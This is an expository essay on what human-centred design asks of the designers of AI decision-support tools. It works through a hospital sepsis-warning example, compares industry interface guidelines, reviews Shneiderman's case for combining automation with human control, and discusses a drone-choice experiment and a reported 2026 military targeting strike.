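# What human-centred design requires of designers of AI decision support

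## AI decision support and human-centred design: the basic ideas

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction, a ranking, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. For example, a doctor looks at a program's assessment of a photographed mole and then makes the diagnosis. A caseworker receives a list of benefit claims, ranked by how likely they are to contain errors, and chooses which to open. Human-centred design is an older practice from engineering and ergonomics in which designers start from people's needs and tasks and test each version of a system with the people who will use it. Since about 2019, researchers and technology companies have tried to combine the two by setting out what the designers of such software owe to the people who rely on it and to the people whose cases it scores.

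### Where support ends and automation begins

Decision support is a kind of automation, and it matters which part of a person's job it takes over. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out. A program that classifies moles does this with part of a dermatologist's job.

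The usual terms for describing automation come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each stage to a different degree.

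For example, hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, takes pulse, temperature and blood results from the patient's record (acquiring) and turns them into a risk score (analysing). It might also propose antibiotics (choosing) and, if the hospital allowed it, send the order to the pharmacy (acting). Warnings, rankings and recommendations differ in how many of these steps they cover.

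| Output | Acquiring | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: "possible sepsis, bed 12" | Software | Software scores the patient and compares the score with a threshold | Person | Person |
| Ranking: "see these patients first" | Software | Software scores the patients and puts them in order | Person, with the order steering attention | Person |
| Recommendation: "start antibiotics" | Software | Software | Software proposes, person decides | Person |

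A warning seems to automate little, but somebody has chosen the score that triggers it, and the nurse hears nothing when a patient scores below it. Rankings are harder to classify. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of how fair people find automation at each stage of a judge's work, treats a computer that filters and prioritises the information it displays as highly automated information acquisition. A ranking by predicted risk also involves analysis, and it can come very close to making the decision, because a caseworker who only has time for the first 50 of 400 claims never really decides anything about claim 51.

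Decision support becomes automation when the system, rather than a person, makes the choice. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal analysis of the EU's data protection law, separates assisting systems, whose suggestions a health professional is free to accept or reject, from partially automated ones, which make the medical decision and ask for human input only in certain cases. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) has a similar "advisory" level, at which the clinician must approve or reject the output and the software can change nothing by itself. A rough test is to ask what happens if nobody decides. If the pharmacy doesn't release an antibiotic until someone approves it, the system is decision support. If the order goes out unless a nurse cancels it in time, the hospital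 has automated the decision, even though the nurse can veto it.

This test concerns only the formal decision. A doctor who signs every recommendation unread still holds the formal decision but has lost human control, meaning the real ability to understand, direct, correct and stop what the system does. The four stages can't show when that has happened. Models of this type are built on a theory of human information processing, and the human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague Kaber that they may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. It seems safest to use the stages to describe what a system does, and to observe what its users do.

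### What language models and agents have changed

The designers of a sepsis score know roughly who will see it and which decision it will inform, but the designers of a chatbot do not. A language model responds to whatever a person types, so the same product can serve as decision support for a manager shortlisting applicants and a parent wondering whether a fever needs a doctor, though nobody planned for either use.

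Language models also make it harder to say what counts as advice. A model that summarises a forty-page case file makes no recommendation, but its summary determines what the reader sees. Xu (2026) warns in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that fluent, human-like output can strongly influence how people think, decide and act, partly through subtle framing. On that view, a summary is as much a form of decision support as a risk score.

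Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps, are borderline cases at the more automated end of decision support. Xu points out that older software waited for instructions, whereas AI systems can now start actions themselves. An agent might search a patient's record, compare it with treatment guidance, draft the antibiotic order and hold it for a signature. It automates the work up to the signature, where it becomes decision support. If the hospital removes the signature step, the agent is no longer decision support, even though the model and its accuracy are unchanged. A single label for the whole product therefore gives a buyer very little information. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), on robots and AI in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input,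 and who approves, overrides and is accountable for it.

### The human-centred design cycle

Human-centred design predates its use in AI. According to *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Chancellor, 2022), engineers in the 1970s were already using "human-oriented design" to distinguish their work from purely technical projects. The standard account today is ISO 9241-210, the part of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) on human-centred design, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). This second edition is a minor revision of the 2010 text. ISO confirmed it on 22 May 2025 and still lists it as current.

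The standard sets out four activities, which would run roughly as follows for the sepsis warning.

1. **Understand the context of use**, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings, including the social and organisational ones. The team watches a ward at night and learns that one nurse covers fourteen beds and often stands far from a screen.
2. **Specify the user requirements.** The team writes down what the nurse needs (to know which patient, how urgent, and why) and derives from those needs what the system must do.
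3. **Produce design solutions**, from paper sketches through to a working interface.
4. **Evaluate the designs against the requirements**, with users, before release and afterwards through long-term monitoring.

The team then repeats these activities. ISO explains that nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start, because many needs emerge only once designers understand the work better and users have something concrete to react to. A nurse who asked for "more information" in an interview may discover, when trying a mock-up, that less information, shown on a phone, would help. After evaluation, the team can therefore return to any earlier activity, including its first description of the ward.

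ISO sets out six principles for the cycle. Designers base their work on an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments; they involve users throughout; they let user-centred evaluation drive the design; they iterate; they address the whole user experience; and they include several disciplines in the team.

All of this concerns process. ISO states that the standard does not cover health or safety in detail, and its examples of interactive systems (vending machines, banking systems, digital television) do not learn from data. A team could follow the cycle faithfully and still release a tool that predicts sepsis poorly if nobody had written a requirement about prediction. The content of such requirements has to come from elsewhere, and human-centred AI is largely an attempt to supply it.

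### Designer, user, affected person, organisation

The word "human" in "human-centred" covers several people who may want different things. The designer is anyone who shapes how the system behaves, its interface or how it fits into the work, including product managers. The user receives the system's output and makes the decision. The affected person is the one the decision is about, and may never see the system. The organisation buys the system, sets the rules for its use and employs the user.

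ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because the standard also addresses effects on people whom designers would not normally count as users. (ISO's definition of "user" is broader than the one used here, since it includes maintenance staff and trainers.) Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, similarly distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are only affected by it. Machine learning creates more indirect stakeholders. Chancellor notes that a face recognition camera at an airport may also capture a passer-by in the background, and that the system depends on everyone whose photograph was used to train it, with or without their consent.

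At the hospital, the disagreement is likely to show up in the choice of alarm threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. At a low threshold, the system catches 18 of them and raises 180 false alarms, so one alarm in eleven is correct. At a high threshold, it catches 12 and raises 40 false alarms, so nearly one in four is correct.

The nurse has good reason to want the high threshold, because each alarm means a walk to the bed. A patient who is about to fall ill wants the low one, though the other 980 would rather avoid needless blood tests and antibiotics. The hospital's managers have to consider deaths, staffing, cost and lawsuits. The designer may care most about whichever accuracy figure sells the product. Their interests also overlap, since the alarm doesn't help patients if the nurse has stopped believing it.

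Van de Poel describes several ways of handling such conflicts. The team can set a minimum that the design must meet for each value, specify one of the values differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. In this case, a new design might interrupt the nurse only for high scores and put the middling ones on a list for the next ward round. The parties can also negotiate, but Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised ones. The patient is clearly at risk of neglect here, because the others negotiate without them.

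### From a value to a requirement

Everyone involved in a project may agree that people should stay in control without having decided how the software should work. Design researchers use a values hierarchy to turn values into design requirements. Values are at the top, norms that specify what a value means in a given setting are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy as an example. In one setting, stakeholders may take privacy to include informed consent, which leads to a requirement that the system process personal data only after the person has explicitly opted in.

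The middle level corresponds closely to a guideline, meaning general advice to designers. For "keep people in control" the three steps might look like this:

- **Value:** people stay in control of decisions about patients.
- **Guideline:** support efficient correction, so that a user can easily put the system right when it is wrong. (The wording is close to one of Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction.)
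- **Requirement:** a nurse can dismiss a sepsis alert and record a reason within ten seconds of opening it; at least 18 of 20 nurses manage this unaided in a test on a working ward; and the system sends no order until a clinician has signed it.

Two people can settle whether the design meets the requirement by timing its use on a hospital ward, even if they never agree on whether it honours the value.

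As Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress, the steps down the hierarchy are not deductions, and people can reasonably dispute each one. Another team might start from the same value and require the system to show the nurse which measurements raised the score, or to let senior doctors move the threshold. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the European digital farming project IoF2020, derives a different norm from user autonomy, which is to refrain from steering users' decisions. It then requires the system to always reveal the available options and show the pros and cons of each. Designers can also work up the hierarchy. Van de Poel suggests taking an existing requirement and asking why designers pursue it, which is a good way to find requirements that no longer serve a purpose.

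A system can also meet a requirement without serving the value behind it. ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use, in the place where people will use it. The sepsis system might pass the ten-second test with all 20 nurses. But if the hospital then disciplines any nurse who dismisses an alert that turns out to be right, nurses will stop dismissing alerts, and the button will give them no control. No change to the interface would fix this, which is one reason to count the organisation as a party in its own right.

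### Two bodies of work

The larger of the two literatures on what designers owe people is called human-centred AI. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) dates its first systematic frameworks to Xu's own work in 2019 and to Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Shneiderman argued that designers can increase automation and human control together. Microsoft's guidelines and a guidebook from Google's People + AI Research group also date from 2019. Together, these works recommend user control, interfaces that people can understand, sound engineering, a safety culture inside the organisation and oversight from outside it. Most of these recommendations extend established practice in software, ergonomics and aviation to systems that learn.

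The literature on contextual morality is much smaller. It starts from an objection by van Berkel, Tag and colleagues, in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that attempts to build human morals into AI usually treat those morals as fixed. They define contextual morality as the moral convictions of a person or group under a specific circumstance, which may change when the circumstance does, and they want AI systems to take account of the change. The ISO cycle asks designers to study and document the context of use, then revise the description as they learn more. Van Berkel and colleagues instead want the running system to respond as the user's context shifts, within a predefined range of solutions.

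## What interface guidelines ask of the designer

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents Microsoft's 18 guidelines for products whose AI features people use directly. Each is a brief instruction starting with a verb, such as "Support efficient dismissal", followed by a sentence of explanation. The team grouped them by when they matter to the user: at first, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time.

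A designer still has to turn each guideline into a requirement. The sepsis warning is a demanding test of this, because the team worked mostly with consumer products, where a mistake usually does little harm.

### From 18 guidelines to one sepsis warning

Two guidelines apply when a nurse first uses the system: make clear what it can do, and make clear how well it can do it. Training and the opening screen would meet the first guideline by explaining that the system scores adult patients from pulse, temperature and blood results, and that it can't read the nurses' notes or see that a patient looks grey.

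The second guideline requires numbers. At the high threshold in the earlier example, 12 of the 52 alarms are correct, and the system misses 8 of the 20 patients who develop sepsis. A designer might publish only the first result ("about one alarm in four is right"), but the nurse needs the second at least as much, because it shows that the absence of an alarm is weak reassurance. A checkable requirement would be that after training, at least 18 of 20 nurses can say roughly how many alarms are false and whether a patient without an alarm might still have sepsis. The standard in consumer software is much lower. One of the practitioners who tested the guidelines for Amershi and colleagues rated a music app's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of this guideline.

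Four guidelines cover ordinary use. The system should interrupt at a suitable time, show information relevant to the current task, match social norms, and avoid reinforcing social biases. For a nurse with fourteen beds, the first two might mean a phone alert that gives the bed number, whether the score is rising or falling, and the age of the last blood sample, with no alert for a patient whom a doctor is already treating for sepsis. To match social norms, the alert should go to the nurse's phone rather than a bedside speaker, so that a visiting daughter doesn't learn of "possible sepsis" from a machine.

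Bias is harder to turn into an interface requirement. Microsoft's wording covers stereotypes in what a system displays and does, but a risk score is more likely to harm a group of patients by missing more of their cases. This harm isn't visible on the screen, so the designer could require the hospital to compare missed cases by age, sex and ethnicity before release, with a maximum gap agreed in advance.

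When the system is wrong, five guidelines apply:

- **Efficient invocation.** A nurse who is uneasy about a patient can request a fresh score without waiting for an alarm.
- **Efficient dismissal.** The ten-second limit on dismissing an alert belongs here.
- **Efficient correction.** If someone has typed a temperature of 39.8 as 36.8, the nurse can fix the entry, and the system recalculates the score within a minute.
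- **Doing less when in doubt.** If the blood results are missing or more than twelve hours old, the screen shows "cannot score" and never a low number.
- **Explaining.** The alert names the measurements that raised the score most, with their values.

Two of these guidelines apply differently on a hospital ward. Microsoft's guideline on doubt concerns uncertainty about the user's goals, as when a phone keyboard offers three or four words instead of inserting one. With the sepsis system, the nurse's goal is clear and the uncertainty is about the patient. The difference is greater for the guideline on dismissal. One practitioner's example of doing it well was a shopping feature low on the page that was "easy to ignore", but a sepsis alert that is easy to ignore puts the patient at risk. The ward therefore needs a requirement that isn't on Microsoft's list, for example that an unanswered alert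 passes to a second nurse after ten minutes.

The remaining seven guidelines deal with use over weeks and months. Microsoft asks designers to make the system remember recent interactions, learn from the user's behaviour, change cautiously, invite feedback on particular outputs, show what effect the user's actions will have, offer global settings, and announce changes. A single exchange can follow several of these guidelines. If the nurse dismisses the alert for bed 12, the system confirms that it won't repeat the alert unless the score rises, and that the recorded reason for dismissing it will go to the monthly review.

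Microsoft's guidelines give users control of global settings, which is sensible for a photo organiser. But a nurse who mutes the sepsis system also mutes it for the patients, and perhaps for the next shift. A named senior clinician should therefore control the alert threshold, and the system should log every change.

To change the model cautiously, the hospital could run a new version silently beside the old one for a month and release it only if it misses no more cases than the old one. It should make that comparison separately for each group of patients. Apple's advice on handling mistakes warns that training an app to recognise dogs better may make it worse at recognising cats, and a sepsis model that improves on surgical patients could likewise get worse on elderly ones. The hospital should then tell staff about the release before their first shift with it, in terms they can use, such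 as "expect about six alarms a night instead of four".

### How Microsoft made and tested the set

The team began with 168 recommendations from academic papers, public articles and industry sources, including Microsoft's internal guidelines. Three members sorted them into 35 concepts and then discarded any that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members tried these on 13 products and features, then merged some and dropped others, leaving 18 guidelines.

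"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" drops or merges some earlier advice that would matter in a hospital. It folds "fallback to a human where appropriate" into the guideline on doing less when in doubt. It omits advice to be especially conservative in the beginning, because this was hard to observe in an interface and belonged with decisions about the model. It also omits a principle from Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative systems (in which person and software can each take the lead), that a system should work out the best action by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties. Choosing an alarm threshold is such a decision, and the 18 guidelines don't cover it, although it affects patients more than anything on the nurse's screen.

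For the main test, the team recruited 49 practitioners in human-computer interaction, mostly researchers, designers and interns, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each took one AI feature of a familiar product, such as email filtering, route planning or step counting, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The 20 products, two of them made by Microsoft, covered ten categories. After removing duplicates and misreadings, the team had 785 examples.

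| Practitioners' judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Guideline applied | 313 |
| Guideline violated | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| Guideline does not apply | 106 |

Practitioners found nearly every guideline applied or violated in every product category, which is reasonable evidence that the guidelines are relevant to a wide range of products. There were two exceptions. Nobody saw the guideline about doing less when in doubt applied or violated in the social networks, or the one about updating cautiously in the activity trackers. Some practitioners said that one session was too short to judge either guideline. Both matter a great deal for a sepsis warning, so its designers would have to use logs and longer trials to check that it follows them.

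The guidelines are also mostly clear. The team reworded nine after practitioners confused some with others, and another eleven experts preferred the new wording for eight of them. The two on social norms and social bias remained the hardest. One participant couldn't see how a navigation app could be biased, while another noticed that it had no setting for walking speed and so was designed as if all its users were healthy. Amershi and colleagues suggest that a more diverse group of evaluators may be needed to spot such biases.

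The study was a fairly gentle test of the guidelines' relevance, though. The team told participants to look for examples and paid them more for examples with screenshots, up to $70 instead of $50. It also set aside 73 answers where participants had marked "does not apply" only because they found no example. That was a fair reading of what the participants meant, but a guideline is of limited use for checking a product if a trained evaluator can't find its effects.

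More importantly, the study didn't record whether users of the products that followed more of the guidelines made better choices, caught more errors or came to less harm. The products were popular even though the practitioners found almost as many violations of the guidelines as applications, so a product can evidently succeed while breaking many of them. Missing explanations were among the most common violations, which shows that the evaluators wanted explanations, but it takes separate experiments to test whether explanations lead people to better decisions. Later surveys asked users what they thought of the 18 guidelines, but liking a feature isn't evidence that it improves decisions either.

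Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need specialised guidelines, and that a system could follow the guidelines on norms and bias and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods.

### How Google and Apple differ

Google and Apple published guidelines within weeks of Microsoft's. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorted all three sets into one structure and measured each company's emphasis on a topic by the share of its guidelines that fell under it. The broad contrasts are still informative, although the measure is rough. It gives a minor tip the same weight as a major principle, and the "nearly 40%" of Microsoft's guidelines that concern users' expectations amounts to about seven guidelines.

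| | Microsoft | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in 2019 | 18 guidelines | 113 guidelines | 59 guidelines |
| Organised by | Stage of the user's experience | Topics for the developer | Inputs and outputs of the system |
| Stated basis | Published research, industry sources and a user study | Product teams and academic research | None; apparently Apple's own design practice |
| Relative emphasis | What users expect of the system and how they think it works | Training data and the model | Smooth use: preventing errors, showing options and confidence |

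The extra attention that Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group gives to the model would change the sepsis project before interface design began. *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, a tutorial for the 2021 second edition, advises teams to ask whether they need AI at all. According to the tutorial, a fixed rule may be better where predictability is important or users need complete transparency. Both conditions apply on a hospital ward, so the designer would have to compare the model with a simple points score for pulse, temperature and breathing rate. Microsoft's guidelines don't call for this comparison because they start from a product that already contains AI. Google also recommends training data as messy as the data the system will receive, which for sepsis means charts with gaps and typing errors.

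Google's other prominent theme is matching users' trust to what the system can do. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the guidebook, recommends telling users which information the system lacks, so that they know when to rely on their own judgement. Its example is a running app that suggests a route after 6pm and adds that its recommendations don't take street lighting into account. On the ward, a message such as "This score does not include the nurses' notes" would serve the same purpose, and seems more useful than a general caution that the system can make mistakes.

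Apple pays most attention to how an error feels to users. It advises developers to match the means of correction to the seriousness of the mistake. It also advises special care with features that act without being asked, because people have less patience when these features make mistakes and may feel less in control. This advice applies to sepsis alerts, which always appear without being requested.

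All three companies have since revised or extended their material. Microsoft's current page, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, still presents the same 18 guidelines, now with a workbook for choosing among them. Its *Design Library overview* offers design patterns and examples that readers can filter by type of AI, including generative AI. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) keeps its six original chapters and adds design patterns, case studies and workshop materials. Its front page gives May 2021 as the last update, although Google's *People-centered AI*, a 2024 session on generative products, described the guidebook as recently updated. Interviews with product teams have since examined how people use it. Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* now have separate pages for machine learning and generative AI.

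### What generative systems have added

Apple has made the most visible additions since 2025. *What's new*, the change log for its design guidance, lists a new page on generative AI in June 2025. In June 2026 Apple added advice to that page on letting people refine results and giving them feedback while the system generates output, and updated its advice on choosing a type of model. If a tool drafted a summary of a patient's night and left out the fluid chart, refining would let the nurse ask for the chart without starting again.

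In Apple's talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the speakers tell developers not to rely on the small language model built into Apple's devices for facts, and to put verified information into the prompt where facts matter. They also ask developers to consider how people will use the output. If an app generates bagel recipes, some will contain nuts, so the app should show an allergy warning or let people set dietary restrictions. This goes further than the 2019 guidelines, which concentrate on the exchange between user and system. In decision support, for example, a nurse may copy a generated summary into the handover notes, where the next shift will read it with no sign of where it came from.

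In the same talk, Apple suggests that when its safety filters block the output of a feature the user didn't request, the app can ignore the error and show nothing. This spares the user of a diary app a confusing message, but it would be dangerous in a warning system on a ward, because a nurse couldn't tell a hidden failure from a healthy patient. The sepsis designer needs to require that any failure to produce a score appears on the nurse's list within a minute.

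Microsoft's advice to update cautiously is also harder to follow with language models, because the hospital's supplier may build on another company's model, and a change to that model can alter the tool's behaviour. Apple's *Generative models and machine learning* describes a framework for testing the effects of such changes. The developer collects representative inputs and sets rules for scoring the responses. Whenever the model or the prompt changes, the developer runs the inputs again and compares the results with earlier runs. A second language model can score qualities such as tone or accuracy. For summaries of patient records, a requirement might be that no new version goes live until it has summarised 200 past cases and clinicians have checked every summary that left out an abnormal result.

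The companies offer less guidance on agents. Apple revised its page on the Siri assistant in 2026 for what it calls Siri AI, but none of the page titles in its design guidelines mentions agents. A designer can extend the 2019 rules to agents in part. If an agent drafts an antibiotic order, the rule "make clear why the system did what it did" has to cover every step, including which records the agent opened. A doctor who spots an outdated allergy entry also has to be able to fix it and have the agent redo only the steps that depended on it.

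### Where the guidelines conflict

Microsoft asks designers to let a system learn from its users and to limit disruptive changes. Amershi and colleagues foresaw that a complex model that keeps learning may be unable to show users what effect their actions will have. Apple also warns that learning from mistakes can make an app unpredictable.

Many patients who have just had surgery run a fever for reasons other than sepsis, so night nurses on the ward might dismiss their alerts. A system that learns from dismissals would then alert less often for surgical patients, including the few who have sepsis, and the day staff would not know about the change. If the system also learns separately from each user, two nurses can see different scores for the same patient.

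Apple's *Defining the role of machine learning in your app* offers a solution by distinguishing features that adapt as people use them, such as Face ID, from features that change only when the app updates. The sepsis score should change only with updates. The system collects dismissals and the reasons for them, people review them, and any improvement arrives in a tested release. This means giving up what Microsoft meant by "learn from user behavior", which was personalising the experience. That is probably right for an alarm that several people share, and personalisation can be limited to the ringtone.

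The advice to explain more also conflicts with the advice to interrupt less. Google PAIR tells designers to give reasons when the stakes are high, and the stakes here are very high. But if each explanation takes thirty seconds to read, the nurses will spend 26 minutes reading explanations for the 52 alarms at the high threshold, and 99 minutes for the 198 alarms at the low threshold. Microsoft asks only that users can access an explanation, and Google advises explaining enough for the user to decide and move on, without trying to describe the whole system. So the alert might carry one line ("temperature 39.4, pulse 124, both rising") and show the rest when the nurse taps it. Even one line can do harm if it is wrong. Apple points out that a wrong explanation magnifies the original mistake, and a nurse who reads "rising pulse" may look for a heart problem when the real fault is a loose sensor.

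The drawback of doing less when in doubt is easier to overlook. Blood results are most likely to be missing for patients whom nobody has examined lately, including some whom a warning system is meant to find. If the software does nothing whenever data are missing, it gives no warning about these patients. If it sends an alert each time it can't produce a score, it adds to the interruptions. A list of unscored patients that the nurse checks on each round is a tolerable compromise, provided that somebody has time to work through it.

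The companies don't rank their guidelines for such cases. In *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, which announced its 18 guidelines, Microsoft warns against treating them as a simple checklist and expects designers to weigh some against others. The workbook on Microsoft's current page leaves that weighing to the product team. Nurses and patients aren't normally on that team, so the hospital would have to insist that they take part.

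## Human control alongside automation

Google's guidebook advises product teams to consider whether to automate a task or help a person do it. Shneiderman, who quoted that advice in 2020, thinks teams usually don't have to choose. He argues that a system can do a great deal by itself and still leave people in charge, and that most designers should aim for that. If he is right, a hospital can let its sepsis software do more of the work without taking control away from the nurses.

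### Shneiderman's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The usual way of describing automation, as a single scale, implies that more automation means less human control.
2. Automation and control are separate quantities, so a designer can raise one without lowering the other.
3. For complex, poorly understood tasks in varying circumstances, systems with much of both perform better and are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

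Designers should therefore usually seek high levels of both human control and automation. Shneiderman makes exceptions for tasks that leave no time for a person to act and tasks that people want to master themselves.

The single scale dates from 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank listed ten levels from human control to a computer acting alone. Each higher level gives the person less control. The car industry's six levels of self-driving follow the same pattern, and Shneiderman admits that his textbook repeated the idea.

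He uses everyday devices to argue for separating the two quantities. A phone camera sets the aperture, focuses and compensates for shaking hands, but the user previews the picture and chooses when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can move the focus by touching the person's face on the screen.

A single scale from human control to full automation works for individual decisions, since either the camera or the photographer sets the aperture. It doesn't work for the camera as a whole, because taking a photograph involves many decisions, and a designer can automate the tedious ones and leave the interesting ones to the user. A whole system can therefore have high levels of both automation and control, provided that somebody has worked out which decisions matter to whom. The four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues already allows some of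 this, since each stage can have its own level of automation. Shneiderman accepts that the stages are a refinement but thinks the model still presents full automation as the goal.

The premise about performance has the least support. Shneiderman's examples are thermostats, lifts, dishwashers and cameras, all chosen because they work well, and he doesn't compare designs that have high levels of both human control and automation with designs that don't. The examples are also mature products that do well-understood jobs, whereas he places complex tasks with varying circumstances, which would include most medical and welfare decisions, at the research frontier.

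### Four quadrants and a painkiller pump

Once automation and control have separate axes, they form four quadrants.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Cycling, playing the piano, baking: people want to do these themselves | Phone cameras; the goal for complex tasks |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers: no time for a person to act |

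Shneiderman shows how one product, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, could fit any of the four combinations of high or low human control and high or low automation. Some patients use these pumps after surgery, during severe cancer or in a hospice.

A plain morphine drip has little automation and little human control. It delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, regardless of how much pain the patient is in.

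Adding automation alone produces a pump that varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors. It is more sophisticated than the drip, but the sensors don't measure how much pain the patient feels, which is what the dose ought to depend on.

Adding only human control produces a pump with a trigger that the patient squeezes when the pain is bad, which supplies the missing information. Because patients could overdose, the pump does not respond to further squeezes for six to ten minutes after each dose, and it limits the total dose over one to four hours. With a ten-minute lockout, a patient can get no more than about six doses an hour.

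The version of the pump with high levels of both human control and automation keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose for that patient and disease. Patients can find out why the pump limits their medication. A control centre in the hospital monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power cuts and other failures, reviews the records and collects data for the next model.

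These designs differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. The drip and the sensor-driven pump still deliver the drug. The two pumps with triggers deliver it only when the patient squeezes the trigger, so a patient who is too drowsy to squeeze gets no more.

The example also shows a problem with the vertical axis, which doesn't distinguish between the people who have control. With the simple trigger, the patient's squeezes determine how much drug they get, within the limits. In the most advanced version, software chooses the size of the dose, so the patient has less control, but they get an explanation, and hospital staff can watch every pump and step in. That may well be a good exchange, but Shneiderman counts both designs as high in human control, even though different people have that control. A design could therefore rate highly because managers gained control while patients lost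 it.

He acknowledges that objective measures of control and autonomy don't exist yet, and calls for research to develop them. Without such measures, placing a design on the chart is a matter of opinion. His paper, for example, uses lifts both as a model of high control with high automation and as a standardised setting where the computer can take over more. A designer would do better to write down what each person involved can understand, direct, correct and stop.

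### Too much of either

Shneiderman doesn't recommend maximizing either automation or human control. His main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which he links to the aircraft's fatal crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor, but its designers believed the software couldn't fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual and didn't train pilots to switch to manual control. Although the pilots were still at the controls, they could hardly correct the software's errors because they didn't know it existed.

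Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Aircraft designers therefore add interlocks, which block an action unless it is safe. A jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Some trains prevent the driver from speeding on curves, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F (about 315°C). The pump's lockout period is another interlock.

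All these devices deliberately take control away from the user, and few users would want it back. On the hospital ward, an interlock might stop anyone from setting the sepsis threshold so high that the alarm never sounds. Interlocks suit cases like this because the designer knows in advance that the action is always wrong. They are much less suitable for judgements such as whether a feverish patient needs antibiotics.

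### When the user has seconds

Shneiderman assigns very fast decisions to the machine. Nobody has time to approve an airbag's deployment, so its makers have to rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. For slower decisions, a doctor or lawyer may have time to think about a recommendation, ask a colleague or look into the reasons for it.

The remaining tasks are both fast, which is a reason to automate them, and poorly understood, which is a reason to keep a person in charge. The framework doesn't establish which reason should take priority.

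In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested such a task with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that flew itself until a problem arose, such as bad weather. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

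Faas and colleagues found that participants with a single option made faster and more accurate decisions than the others. Participants with a single option also felt less responsible for the crash, less able to have caused it and less knowledgeable about the situation. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options.

The AI system improved decisions only when it left people a single option. Surprisingly, cutting six options to two didn't help, even though a guess would then be right half the time instead of one time in six. The likely reason is that the system removed the most unsuitable actions first, and people would have rejected those anyway.

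Participants could refuse the single option, but refusing couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The same screen can offer a real choice when the user has an alternative. For example, a doctor who declines a recommended antibiotic can prescribe a different one.

No design tested in this experiment both achieved the best accuracy and left the person feeling in charge. The participants weren't trained drone operators and nothing real was at stake, so experts might do better with two or four options. Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible, but an organisation that keeps a person in the process so that someone answers for the outcome should worry if that person feels little responsibility for it.

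A harder case comes from the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. One strike destroyed a school in the city of Minab and killed more than 100 children (the counts differ). The US commander says in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. Most of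 the reported causes arose before that decision. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the former military site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. It is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional check of the intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* also cites old satellite images and excessive reliance on Maven, which staff apparently expected to spot outdated information. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The reported causes rest on officials' accounts, because the Pentagon hasn't published its full investigation. If those accounts are right, a person could have stopped the strike but had little chance of knowing that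 they should.

### Tired supervisors and the idea of a teammate

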